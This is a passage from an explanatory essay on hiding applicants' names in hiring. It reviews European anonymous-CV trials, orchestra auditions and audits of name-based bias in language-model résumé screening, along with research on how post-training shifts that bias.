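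Dastin did not report whether the weight on those verbs rose after the edit or had been just as high before, so they may already have been acting as a proxy. His account therefore does not prove that bias moves when someone blocks its first route, though people often cite it as proof. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon shut it down. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

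*Bias in Bios*, by De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), is closer to a controlled test. They collected nearly 400,000 short biographies from the web and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation, once with the full text and once after deleting first names and pronouns. With the full text, the classifiers were less likely to identify a woman's occupation correctly than a man's in mostly male occupations, and the reverse was true in mostly female ones. Deleting the names and pronouns narrowed these gaps but did not eliminate them.

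Both sides of the debate can cite that result, because redaction reduced the gap but did not close it. The researchers trained a new classifier on the redacted text, so the remaining gap may come partly from proxies that already had an effect before redaction and partly from the new classifier relying more on proxies once the identity cues were gone.

### Why the argument does not carry over automatically

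Unlike Amazon, most employers who use a language model do not train it on their own records, so deleting a name does not change the model's weights.

Yang and Dobbie distinguish between estimation, when a program sets its weights using past records, and prediction, when it applies them to a new person. All of the substitution in the formula happens during estimation. If the employer in the example had trained its model with the group field and blanked that field only for new applicants, the club would have kept its weight of 0 and the gap would have closed completely. Yang and Dobbie recommend including race during estimation because this keeps the other weights from absorbing the effect of race.

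A language model could still produce the same gap without retraining, by inferring who belongs to the minority. In the example, 80% of club members and 20% of non-members do. If a model estimates those chances as it reads and scales its 4-point penalty to match, it will take 3.2 points from members and 0.8 from everyone else. These are the same penalties the retrained model applied, so the 1.44-point gap returns. The recruiters who could no longer see convictions presumably did something similar, though less accurately.

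The model could also have learned a direct penalty on the proxy during its original training. Much of the text that language models learn from never states the race of the people it describes, so dialects, colleges and clubs could have absorbed some of the effect of race, as the club did in the example. A penalty learned then would be a remaining proxy effect rather than substitution.

An employer can recreate the original mechanism by fine-tuning a language model on the employer's past hiring decisions with the names removed. If those decisions were biased, the training will reward the model for using any remaining details that predict them, as it did with Amazon's model.

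## Trials that hid names from employers, and the case that hiding can backfire

Public employers and governments in Europe have tried hiding the names of real applicants since 2004, with conflicting results. In the Swedish city of Gothenburg, women and immigrants got more interviews when managers could not see who they were. In France, immigrants, their children and people from poor neighbourhoods got fewer. The results seem to depend largely on how employers treated these groups when they could see the names.

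### The French trial

In 2006 France passed a law that required companies with more than 50 employees to use anonymous CVs, but the government never issued the decree needed to enforce it. Instead, the public employment service, Pôle emploi, tested the idea on volunteer companies in eight départements from November 2009 to November 2010. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon evaluated the trial in a report, *Evaluation de l'impact du CV anonyme* (2011), and a journal article, *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015).

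Pôle emploi advisers could invite a company to join the trial if it had more than 50 employees, was advertising a job lasting over three months, and had asked the agency to preselect candidates. According to J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, 1,005 companies agreed, 62% of those invited. The adviser selected a batch of suitable CVs before a computer decided at random whether the company would see the names. Advisers who knew the result earlier might have chosen different people for the anonymous jobs. Some advisers ran the draw too early, and the researchers dropped jobs where the rules were broken.

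For the anonymous jobs, Pôle emploi deleted each applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children from the CV and left the rest unchanged. The adviser also arranged the interviews, so recruiters didn't learn who the applicants were until they met them.

J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* explains that the researchers counted as minority candidates anyone born abroad, anyone with immigrant parents, and anyone living in a deprived neighbourhood. The 2011 report gives these candidates' chances of an interview:

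| | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |

Hiding names cut minority candidates' chances of an interview by more than half. Companies held about as many interviews as before, so the interviews minority candidates lost went to others. According to J-PAL, whose figures follow the later article, the gap in interview rates grew from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and the gap in hiring widened by 3.7 points.

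The trial showed no sign that anonymous CVs made recruitment slower or worse, two things employers had worried about. Companies that received them filled as many jobs, took about as long, and kept as many recruits after the probation period as companies that received ordinary CVs. But Pôle emploi deleted the details and arranged the interviews, which a company would normally have to do itself.

### Why minority candidates lost out

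The 13-point gap arose among recruiters who saw no names, so it must come from the rest of the CV, including real differences in experience as well as proxies. When recruiters did see names, something offset most of that disadvantage. Behaghel and colleagues offer two explanations.

One explanation is that companies volunteered for the trial, so those most likely to discriminate could decline. J-PAL reports that, among companies that could see names, those that had joined the trial were twice as likely to interview minority candidates as those that had refused. The volunteers may have been trying to hire more minority staff, and hiding names would have kept them from doing so.

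The other explanation is that a name or address helps a recruiter interpret the rest of a CV. Minority candidates in the trial had more gaps in their work histories. A recruiter who knows that an applicant lives in a deprived neighbourhood may put a gap down to the difficulty of finding work there, but may take it as a sign of a poor worker if the address is hidden.

Some invented numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose that half of all applicants belong to a minority, and that 40% of minority applicants and 20% of the others have a career gap. A recruiter who sees names takes 2 points off a minority applicant's score for a gap and 6 points off anyone else's. On average, minority applicants lose 0.8 points and the others lose 1.2.

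When names are hidden, the recruiter must treat every gap alike and takes off the average of the old deductions, 3.3 points, for each one. Minority applicants then lose 1.3 points on average and the others lose 0.7. This moves minority applicants from 0.4 points ahead to 0.7 behind, although the recruiter is no harsher overall.

In this example, hiding names increases the penalty minority applicants face for a career gap, which is a form of substitution. It happens only because the recruiter has lost a reason to overlook the gap. The recruiter isn't using the gap to guess anyone's background, as employers apparently used race to guess at criminal records after "ban the box". For majority applicants, the penalty falls from 6 points to 3.3, so an experiment that compared anonymous CVs only with majority-named ones would miss the harm.

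The two explanations fit together, since companies that want to hire minority candidates are also likely to forgive their career gaps. J-PAL reports that the volunteers gave less weight to gaps and other negative signals when the candidate belonged to a minority. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers randomized which CVs had names hidden but not which had career gaps, and CVs with gaps may differ in other ways.

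The economists also seem to have changed their minds about self-selection. In the 2011 report they wrote that it was not the explanation, or not the only one, because some of the recruiters came from companies that did not already have exemplary records. They found no sign that recruiters who saw names had behaved unusually well because researchers were watching. By 2015 self-selection was one of their two main explanations.

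A compulsory scheme might have worked better if self-selection is the main reason, because it would have included the companies that refused. But if context is the main reason, a compulsory scheme could also hurt minority candidates at any company that would have made allowances for them. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of the trial, without testing a compulsory scheme. J-PAL notes that the effect of one might be quite different.

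### The argument for letting recruiters see names

Critics who oppose hiding names on these grounds can accept that recruiters discriminate. They argue that applicants' histories differ partly because earlier employers and schools treated them unequally, and that a fair recruiter needs to know who the applicants are to judge those histories properly. Two years without work may reveal little about an applicant whom most employers turn away because of a foreign name. In Bohren and colleagues' terms, hiding the name removes direct discrimination but leaves the effects of systemic discrimination in the application, and recruiters can't correct for them without knowing who the applicant is.

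The personnel office of Gunnared, a city district in Gothenburg, objected to anonymous applications because it saw them as a hindrance to its work on ethnic diversity. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007) note in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?* that to hide an immigrant's origin, an employer must also hide where the applicant studied and worked. Someone with a degree from a prestigious foreign university and an international career may therefore look worse on an anonymous form.

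The argument that hiding identity cues can backfire depends on recruiters using those cues generously. An address may lead one recruiter to forgive a career gap and another to reject the applicant. Favouring minority candidates can also conflict with the law. Sweden lets employers prefer the under-represented sex when candidates are equally qualified, but not ethnic minorities.

### Did French women benefit?

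The French trial had a more encouraging result for women whose recruiter was a man. The 2011 report found that recruiters favoured applicants like themselves. When male recruiters could see names, 1 woman in 27 got an interview, compared with 1 man in 5. When they could not, 1 woman in 6 got an interview, compared with 1 man in 13. Hiding names also raised women's chances of getting the job from 1 in 167 to 1 in 17, while men's fell from 1 in 34 to 1 in 59.

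Female recruiters showed the opposite pattern, though more weakly. The two patterns cancelled out, so hiding names did not improve women's chances on average. It also did not help older applicants on average, although young recruiters chose more of them when they could not see ages. The report suggested that companies could instead make recruiters aware of the habit or have a more varied group select CVs.

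Even the result for male recruiters should be read with caution. With gender hidden, women had more than twice the men's chance of an interview, though the chances should have been close if their CVs were equally good. The women may have had better CVs for these jobs, or the gap may have been luck. A hiring rate of 1 in 167, in a trial with 1,268 applicants, must rest on very few people.

The abstract of the 2015 article mentions only the harm to minority candidates, and J-PAL's account of the published results reports no gain for women. So the trial suggests at most that anonymous CVs help women when men are judging them, not that they help women in general.

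### Gothenburg and Helsinki

If hiding names hurts groups that employers favour, it should help groups they disfavour. The most detailed evidence for this comes from Gothenburg, where the city council wanted more immigrants in municipal jobs. From October 2004 to June 2006, two of the city's 21 districts used anonymous forms to choose whom to interview. The district of Gunnared kept its normal procedure and served as the comparison. Åslund and Nordström Skans followed 3,529 applicants for 109 openings, mainly in childcare, schools, social services and health care.

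Applicants for the anonymous jobs filled in a form about their education and experience. They were told not to reveal their gender, ethnicity, school or university, because a foreign school would identify many applicants as immigrants. Managers picked interviewees from the forms and then received the full applications. The hiding was imperfect because about 11% of the forms still named a place of education and some applicants phoned the manager.

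The researchers recorded how well each person's education and experience matched the advertisement, and compared applicants for the same opening. The table gives the remaining differences, in percentage points. The effect of hiding comes from a combined model, so it can differ slightly from a simple subtraction.

| | Normal procedure | Anonymous procedure | Effect of hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's chance of an interview, compared with men's | −6.0 | +2.8 | +8.8 |
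| Non-Western applicants' chance of an interview, compared with Swedes' | −8.9 | −0.4 | +8.4 |
| Women's chance of a job offer, compared with men's | −3.8 | +2.9 | +6.7 |
| Non-Western applicants' chance of a job offer, compared with Swedes' | −2.1 | −2.4 | −0.3 |

Under the normal procedure, non-Western applicants had roughly half the usual chance of an interview, and with anonymous forms that disadvantage almost disappeared. The disadvantage had existed in Gunnared, whose personnel office had opposed anonymity because it valued diversity. But managers below that office chose whom to interview, and they evidently favored Western applicants. An employer's stated commitment to diversity is therefore a poor guide to whether hiding names will help its applicants.

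Gothenburg also avoided some of the self-selection that affected France. The two districts volunteered, but the managers who chose interviewees had no direct say in whether to take part. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the managers who had used anonymous forms viewed them negatively and 24% positively.

Still, the city did not choose the districts at random, and they differed greatly. In Gunnared 48% of residents were born abroad, compared with 15% in Centrum, one of the two anonymous districts. Managers in the two districts may have treated applicants differently for reasons unrelated to the forms. It is reassuring that the effect on non-Western applicants was somewhat stronger in Kortedala, the other anonymous district, than in Centrum, because Kortedala resembled Gunnared more closely.

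The Gothenburg trial also hid more than the French one. French recruiters still saw the whole body of the CV, while Swedish managers saw a standard form without school names, photographs or cover letters. The form removed proxies along with identity cues, so not all of the gain can be credited to hiding names. With these details hidden, managers gave significantly more weight to one that matters for the job, whether applicants had the type of education the advertisement asked for. Applicants with Swedish degrees gained more than those with foreign degrees, possibly because some managers still recognised foreign training.

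Helsinki introduced a newer pilot in 2020, according to VATT's *Anonymous recruitment*. The city hid applicants' identities for some job titles but not others. In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023) compared the two sets of jobs before and during the pilot. This method controls for fixed differences between job titles, which the Gothenburg study could not do because it had no data from before its trial.

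Hiding identities led the city to hire more people with foreign names. It had no effect on how long recruits stayed or how much they earned, so there is no sign that managers made worse choices with less information. When the city later let managers decide whether to use anonymous hiring, they self-selected, as the French companies had. Kanninen and colleagues think this self-selection could explain why their results differ from some earlier research, and they conclude that anonymity can work, at least when managers cannot opt out.

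Trials in the Netherlands and Germany had similar results. Bøg and Kranendonk (2011) studied anonymous job applications to a Dutch city's administration in 2006 and 2007. Minority applicants got fewer interviews than others under the normal procedure, and anonymity removed the difference. In Germany, the government's anti-discrimination agency commissioned a pilot with five companies and three public employers, including Deutsche Post, L'Oréal and the Family Ministry. The Local's *No-name job letters 'help women and migrants'* (2012) reports that the pilot covered 8,500 applications, and that women and foreigners were more likely to get an interview when they applied anonymously.

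### When evaluators already favour the group

Two randomised experiments studied evaluators who favoured women or minorities. Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann, who also reviewed the European trials, ran one of them at a European economics research institute that was hiring new PhDs. They removed names, gender, age, nationality and contact details from randomly selected applications. Women were more likely than men to be invited to an interview when applications were not anonymous, but that advantage disappeared when they were.

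In the other experiment, *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017), Hiscox and colleagues asked more than 2,100 public servants from 14 agencies in the Australian Public Service to shortlist candidates for a hypothetical senior job. Some saw CVs with names and others saw the same CVs without them. Those who saw names were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men. They were also 5.8% more likely to shortlist minority men and 8.6% more likely to shortlist minority women. Hiding names would have removed the advantage that women and minority candidates had.

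The public servants knew that nobody would get a job, and people may be more generous in an exercise than when they have to work with the person they choose. The experiment shows that hiding names can remove an advantage for minority candidates, but it is weak evidence that real Australian agencies gave them one. Some recent language models also favour minority names, as in the audit by Gao and colleagues, so hiding names from those models could have the same effect.

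### Orchestras and the screen

The most famous evidence for blind selection comes from orchestra auditions, which many American orchestras began holding behind a screen in the 1970s and after. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) used audition records to test whether this helped women, comparing how the same musician did with and without a screen. They estimated that the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50 percent.

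Auditions suit this kind of experiment because a jury can judge the music without knowing anything about the player's past. A screen hides the musician's identity and almost every proxy for it. Some orchestras also laid carpet on the stage so that the jury could not hear whether a candidate was wearing high heels. Employers can't judge résumés this way because they need to know the applicant's history.

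The statistics are weaker than the study's fame suggests. Goldin and Rouse acknowledged that some of their estimates had large standard errors and that one result, from semi-final rounds, persistently went in the opposite direction. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy to support the large effects people quote from the paper.

Critics also point out that, in a simple comparison, women did relatively worse in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse attributed this to a change in who auditioned, since the screen seemed to attract women who were less successful on average. They therefore compared each musician's results in blind auditions with the same musician's results in open ones. This correction makes sense, but it relies on the small number of musicians who auditioned both ways. The study makes it plausible that screens helped women, but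 it doesn't establish by how much.

### Does the direction of bias predict the result?

The table compares the trials. In every case, hiding names seems to have moved decisions against whichever group the evaluators had favoured.

| Trial | Who could not see names, and when | Whom evaluators favoured when they saw names | What changed without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2009–10 | Recruiters at volunteer companies, until the interview | Probably minority candidates, compared with others who had similar CVs | Minority candidates got fewer interviews and jobs |
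| Gothenburg, 2004–06 | Managers in two districts, until the interview | Men and people of Swedish origin | Women and non-Western applicants got more interviews; women also got more job offers |
| Helsinki, from 2020 | Managers hiring for certain job titles | Probably people with Finnish names | The city hired more people with foreign names |
| Dutch city, 2006–07 | City recruiters, until the interview | Majority applicants | The interview gap disappeared |
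| German pilot | Five companies and three public employers, until the interview | Probably men and Germans | Women and foreigners were likelier to get interviews |
| Economics PhDs | A research institute, until the interview | Women | Women lost their advantage |
| Australian Public Service, 2017 | Public servants making a hypothetical shortlist | Women and minority candidates | These candidates lost their advantage |
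| American orchestras | Juries, in some or all rounds | Probably men | Women probably advanced more often |

Rinne (2014), in *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, similarly concluded from the European trials that anonymous applications help where discrimination is already high but may only postpone discrimination.

But some of this agreement is circular. Where the third column says "probably", the evidence for how evaluators leaned comes mostly from the results of hiding names, so those cases cannot test the prediction independently. In Australia, evaluators saw the same CVs with and without names, so their preference and the effect of hiding names are the same measurement. The best tests are trials with real applicants and separate evidence of how evaluators leaned. Gothenburg has such evidence from its comparison district, and France has some from the companies that refused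 to take part.

The French trial also shows how the gap an employer sees can mislead. The interview rate for minority candidates was 2.4 points below that of other candidates when names were visible and 13 points below when names were hidden, so seeing the names had narrowed the gap by almost 11 points. An employer who saw only the first figure would conclude, wrongly, that recruiters disfavoured minority candidates and that hiding names would help. A correspondence audit would be a better guide, because it compares paired applications that differ only in the name.

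The subtraction also counts any change in how recruiters read the rest of the CV as an effect of the name. None of these trials varied a proxy and a name independently, so none can show whether recruiters relied more on proxies once names were hidden or whether the proxies had the same effect all along. The French evidence on career gaps comes closest, but the researchers observed those gaps instead of assigning them.

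### From interview to job offer

Anonymity usually ends at the interview, where a manager who would have rejected a foreign name on paper can still reject the person. This seems to have happened in the Gothenburg trial, where non-Western applicants' chance of an interview rose by about 8 percentage points but their chance of a job offer did not rise.

The trial was too small to prove that interviewers cancelled the gain, though. The city made only 167 job offers to 684 interviewees, or about one for every four. If the additional non-Western interviewees had succeeded at that rate, non-Western applicants' chance of a job offer would have risen by about 2 percentage points. The researchers estimated a change of about zero, with a margin of error of roughly 4 points either way, so the data are consistent with losing all of the gain at interview or none of it.

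The result for women has the opposite problem. By the same arithmetic, their gain of 8 or 9 points at the interview stage should have raised their chance of a job offer by about 2 points, but the estimate was 6.7. Anonymous forms cannot make managers treat women better in the interview itself. The forms may have led managers to invite stronger women, or managers in the anonymous districts may have treated women better anyway. In the second case, the comparison with Gunnared would exaggerate the forms' effect.

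In other trials, the effects of anonymity on interviews did not always last until hiring. In the Dutch city, anonymity gave minority and majority applicants equal access to interviews, but their chances of a job offer were similar with or without it. In Helsinki, the effect appeared in actual hires. In France, both the harm to minority candidates and the gains for women whose recruiters were men lasted until hiring. An employer that counts only interviews may therefore overestimate the effect of anonymity.

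### Who applies when names are hidden

Hiding names can also change who applies. When Helsinki announced that it would hire anonymously, it received more applications. The increase came from women, not from people with foreign names, so the rise in foreign-named recruits was not just a result of more such people applying. In Gothenburg, the anonymous jobs attracted about 23 applicants per opening, compared with 45 for the comparison jobs, possibly because applicants had to fill in a special form instead of sending their usual CV.

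Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment for *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*. Participants playing candidates took a short coding test, then chose between a guaranteed payment and applying for a better-paid opportunity. Other participants played recruiters and earned more if they hired people who had done well on the test. Every résumé showed the candidate's education, favourite subject and some of their test answers. Half of the recruiters also saw the candidate's gender and age.

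Recruiters who saw gender were less likely to hire a woman than someone else with the same résumé. Women were more willing to apply when the résumé hid their gender, while men were equally willing either way. People who had done well on the test wanted anonymity most, the opposite of what Goldin and Rouse found among musicians. When recruiters couldn't see gender and age, the people they hired were no less skilled on average, and the shares of women and older people among them were at least as large.

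After a rejection, women and older candidates became less willing to apply again, especially if the recruiter had not seen their gender and age. A woman whose gender was hidden can't blame prejudice for the rejection, so she is more likely to conclude that she isn't good enough. Some of the extra applications that anonymity attracts may therefore disappear after the first round of rejections, although an online game with small payments is only weak evidence of how people behave over a real job search.

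## What language models do when they can see the name

In the trials with human recruiters, hiding names disadvantaged whichever group the recruiters had favoured. An employer who uses a language model therefore needs to know which names the model favours, and by how much, before deleting them. In several early tests, models favoured White or male names. In most tests of later models, they slightly favoured Black or female names, and two audits from autumn 2026 found almost no effect.

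### One question, fourteen models

Gao and colleagues asked every model the same question about the same applicants, so differences between the models cannot come from the test. They started with 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs at large American companies and wrote four pairs of profiles for each. The two profiles in each pair differed only in name. They gave each model the company, job title, place and date of the advertisement, but not its text, followed by one profile. They told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

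For the gender test, the researchers paired men with women of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs per model. The table shows gaps in approval rates, in percentage points. A positive gap means that White or male names were approved more often, and "n.s." marks gaps that could easily be due to chance.

| Model | Profiles approved in the race test | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
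| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | not tested |
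| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured White names or men. Nine of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, although the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models in the gender test favoured women.

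Some of these gaps are larger than they look in percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo approved nearly all profiles, so a gap of 2.12 points means it rejected about 10% of Black-named profiles and 8% of White-named ones. Claude 3 Haiku approved only a quarter of profiles, and a woman's name made approval about 25% more likely.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models. Their findings on newer models have good support, since they cover thirteen models from eight companies, but the comparison with the older generation depends on a single model that gave one-word answers without seeing a job description. Approval rates can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the applicants. GPT-oss-120b approved 13% of profiles in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the question was the same.

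### Older tests that favoured White names

Some other early evidence agrees with the GPT-3.5-turbo result. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that models tended to favour White applicants when writing more than 2 million e-mails telling applicants whether they had got a job.

The most lopsided result comes from *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), which tested three models of a different kind, called embedding models. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. Texts with similar content have arrows that point in similar directions. To screen applicants, software embeds the job description and every résumé, then ranks the résumés by cosine similarity, which measures how closely each résumé's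 arrow lines up with the job description's.

Wilson and Caliskan used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé and examined the 10% that best matched each job. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every comparison.

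A chat model might treat the same résumés quite differently from an embedding model. In retrieval, the name is part of the text that the software compares, so it can change the similarity score even though it has nothing to do with the job. Small changes are enough to reorder applicants, because résumés from the right occupation scored only 0.0437 higher on average than résumés from the wrong one. If two copies of a résumé differ only in the name, the name determines which ranks higher, whereas a chat model can approve both. Developers also usually train chat models to avoid open discrimination, while they train embedding models mainly to match related texts.

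The results depended on how common a name was as well as the race it suggested. In the main test, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black ones, which mirrors the relative sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan switched to White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. Real Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage, because their names do tend to be rarer, but deleting the names would remove the effects of both their rarity and the race they suggest.

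The 85.1% figure also measures only how often White names did better, not by how much. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) used the same data to compare how often one of the models put Black men and White men in its top 50. They divided the lower selection rate by the higher one and got 0.763 on average, just under the 0.8 that American regulators treat as a warning sign. But the average would fall below 1 by chance, because the lower rate is always divided by the higher one, whichever group it belongs to. Drawing 50 people at random from a large, evenly mixed pool would give an average of about 0.81. The typical disparity may therefore have been much smaller than 85.1% suggests.

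### Real applications for teaching jobs

An audit that used real applications got the opposite result, even from GPT-3.5. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to get applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district. They took the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview, and made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities so that the college would not conflict with the name.

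Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral read the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. They summarised the applicant's qualifications and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller in the Mistral models.

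The researchers ran further tests on GPT-3.5, which still favoured women and minorities when they reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or told it to follow American anti-discrimination guidance. The racially diverse district might have influenced the ratings, so they also replaced its name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, but this made little difference.

This is evidence against the idea that models from 2023 favoured White names in general. The two teams may have tested different versions of GPT-3.5, since OpenAI released several. But Gaebler and colleagues also tested other models from 2023, such as Claude 2, and found no general preference for White applicants.

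### Choosing between a man and a woman

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was better. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again, so each CV appeared once under each gender. Across 70 professions and about 30,700 choices, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model favored women, and the preference tended to be stronger in professions where more women work. When the CVs also stated the candidate's gender, the models picked the woman 58.9% of the time.

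The order of the CVs mattered more than the names. The models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, and only one of the 22 models preferred the second.

Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B". At first every man was A and every woman was B, and the models chose A 52.3% of the time, so the labels gave men a small advantage. When Rozado divided the letters evenly between the sexes, every model chose men and women equally often, which was inevitable because the CVs were otherwise the same. A replacement for a name can introduce its own bias, so employers should assign the labels and the order of the CVs at random.

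An advantage of 57 to 43 probably overstates how much a woman's name helps in ordinary screening. The models had to choose between two similar candidates, so even a slight preference could decide the choice. When they scored each CV separately from 1 to 10, women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no single model showed a significant difference. Language models also wrote the CVs, and real CVs may vary more.

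### The newest models

Names had almost no measurable effect in two audits of more recent models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro on decisions about hiring, lending and emergency care. For each kind of decision, they put 40 different names on each of 12 fictitious applications. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four, with ties allowed. None of the 36 comparisons the researchers chose in advance was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

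In hiring, the models approved Black-named applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White-named ones, a difference within the margin of error. But they rated Black-named applicants 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. The rating difference could be a real but tiny preference for Black names, since four of the five models showed it. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, those models' rating gap in favor of Black names shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009.

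The yes-or-no result offers limited reassurance, because a name can change a decision only when an application is borderline, and few of the 12 hiring applications may have been. Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of job and profile, so a name had many more chances to affect the result. Qwen3.5, which was tested in both audits, favoured Black names by about 1 point in their audit.

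*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two even newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 CVs. The models judged each CV on seven criteria, and a formula combined those judgments into a score out of 100. Adding a name, or stating the applicant's gender, ethnicity or origin, had no significant effect on average scores or ranks.

The researchers also had the models score the unchanged CVs seven times to see how much the results varied on their own. In a typical run, 30% of the candidates who belonged on GPT-6 Luna's five-person shortlists dropped off, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Adding a name removed 35% to 44% of shortlisted candidates with Luna and about 4% to 15% with Sol. Names therefore changed Luna's shortlists roughly as much as running the model again did, and changed Sol's less than running it again did.

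Ul Haq and colleagues point out that such noise can hide a small bias. They also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its scores barely changed between runs, so they could detect tiny effects. Compared with CVs with White names, JEV scored CVs with Black names 0.24 points out of 100 higher and CVs with Asian names 0.11 points lower.

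### Addresses

Redaction usually removes addresses too, but researchers have studied their effect on language models much less. *Nigerian Software Engineer or American Data Scientist?* (2024) had a language model recruit teams of six programmers from profiles on GitHub, a website where people publish code. Over 100 runs, the average team had 1.3 members from the United States, 1.5 from India, and 1.6 each from Nigeria and Poland. But the profiles belonged to different people, so the model may have responded to something other than their location.

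Vohra and Ravikiran included some applications that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models ranked them equal every time. But they matched the neighbourhoods with one another, so this does not show how a model would treat a postcode in a deprived district, which is the kind most likely to harm an applicant.

### Why the tests disagree

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training changed the direction of the bias. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict huge amounts of text, when developers train it to follow instructions and behave acceptably. On this account, early models absorbed a preference for White names from the text, later post-training pushed models towards minority names, and better methods have since brought some of them close to neutral.

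*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models and detected 22 gender biases, all in favour of women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all in favour of minorities. It suggests, as one explanation, that training against discrimination may have overcorrected. Comparing the same model before and after post-training would be one way to check this.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison for ten pairs of models. They created candidates for 177 occupations and stated each candidate's race, gender and disability instead of hinting at them with a name. Post-training made the advantages of Black and female candidates about five times as large. Across all the post-trained models in the study, Black candidates were 8% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical White ones, and women were 13% more likely than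 men.

This is strong evidence that post-training makes models respond more to a candidate's identity, but it doesn't support the whole account. Before post-training, the models already favored Black candidates by about 2%, calculated from the published figures. Post-training enlarged that preference rather than reversing an earlier one for White candidates. The models also gave qualifications little weight before post-training, which increased that weight by 235% to 352%. Some of the increase in the effect of race may therefore come from models paying more attention to the whole application.

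In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran a similar comparison using names and graduation dates. Post-training moved decisions slightly towards Black and female applicants, but it also made models 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. Wang and colleagues found that post-training worsened a penalty for disabled applicants. If developers had taught models to compensate for disadvantage in general, older and disabled applicants should have gained too. One possible reason they did not is that training data contains less about them. In the data for Olmo 3, a model whose training material is public, Wang and colleagues found less discussion of how people treat disability than of race or gender.

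Word counts do not explain the change, though. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) tracks how readily models assume that a worker is a woman. The odds of that assumption were 2.31 times those of the untrained model after the first stage of post-training and 3.14 times after the last. Yet female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the first stage's data, which the researchers considered too little to explain the shift.

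The other explanation is that the tests differ. GPT-3.5 favoured White names when it gave one-word answers about entry-level jobs, and minority names when it assessed full applications from teachers. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred women in Rozado's experiment, as did every other model tested there, but ranked men higher in *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025). *FAIRE* put the men's and women's names on different résumés, so the quality of the résumés may have affected the result.

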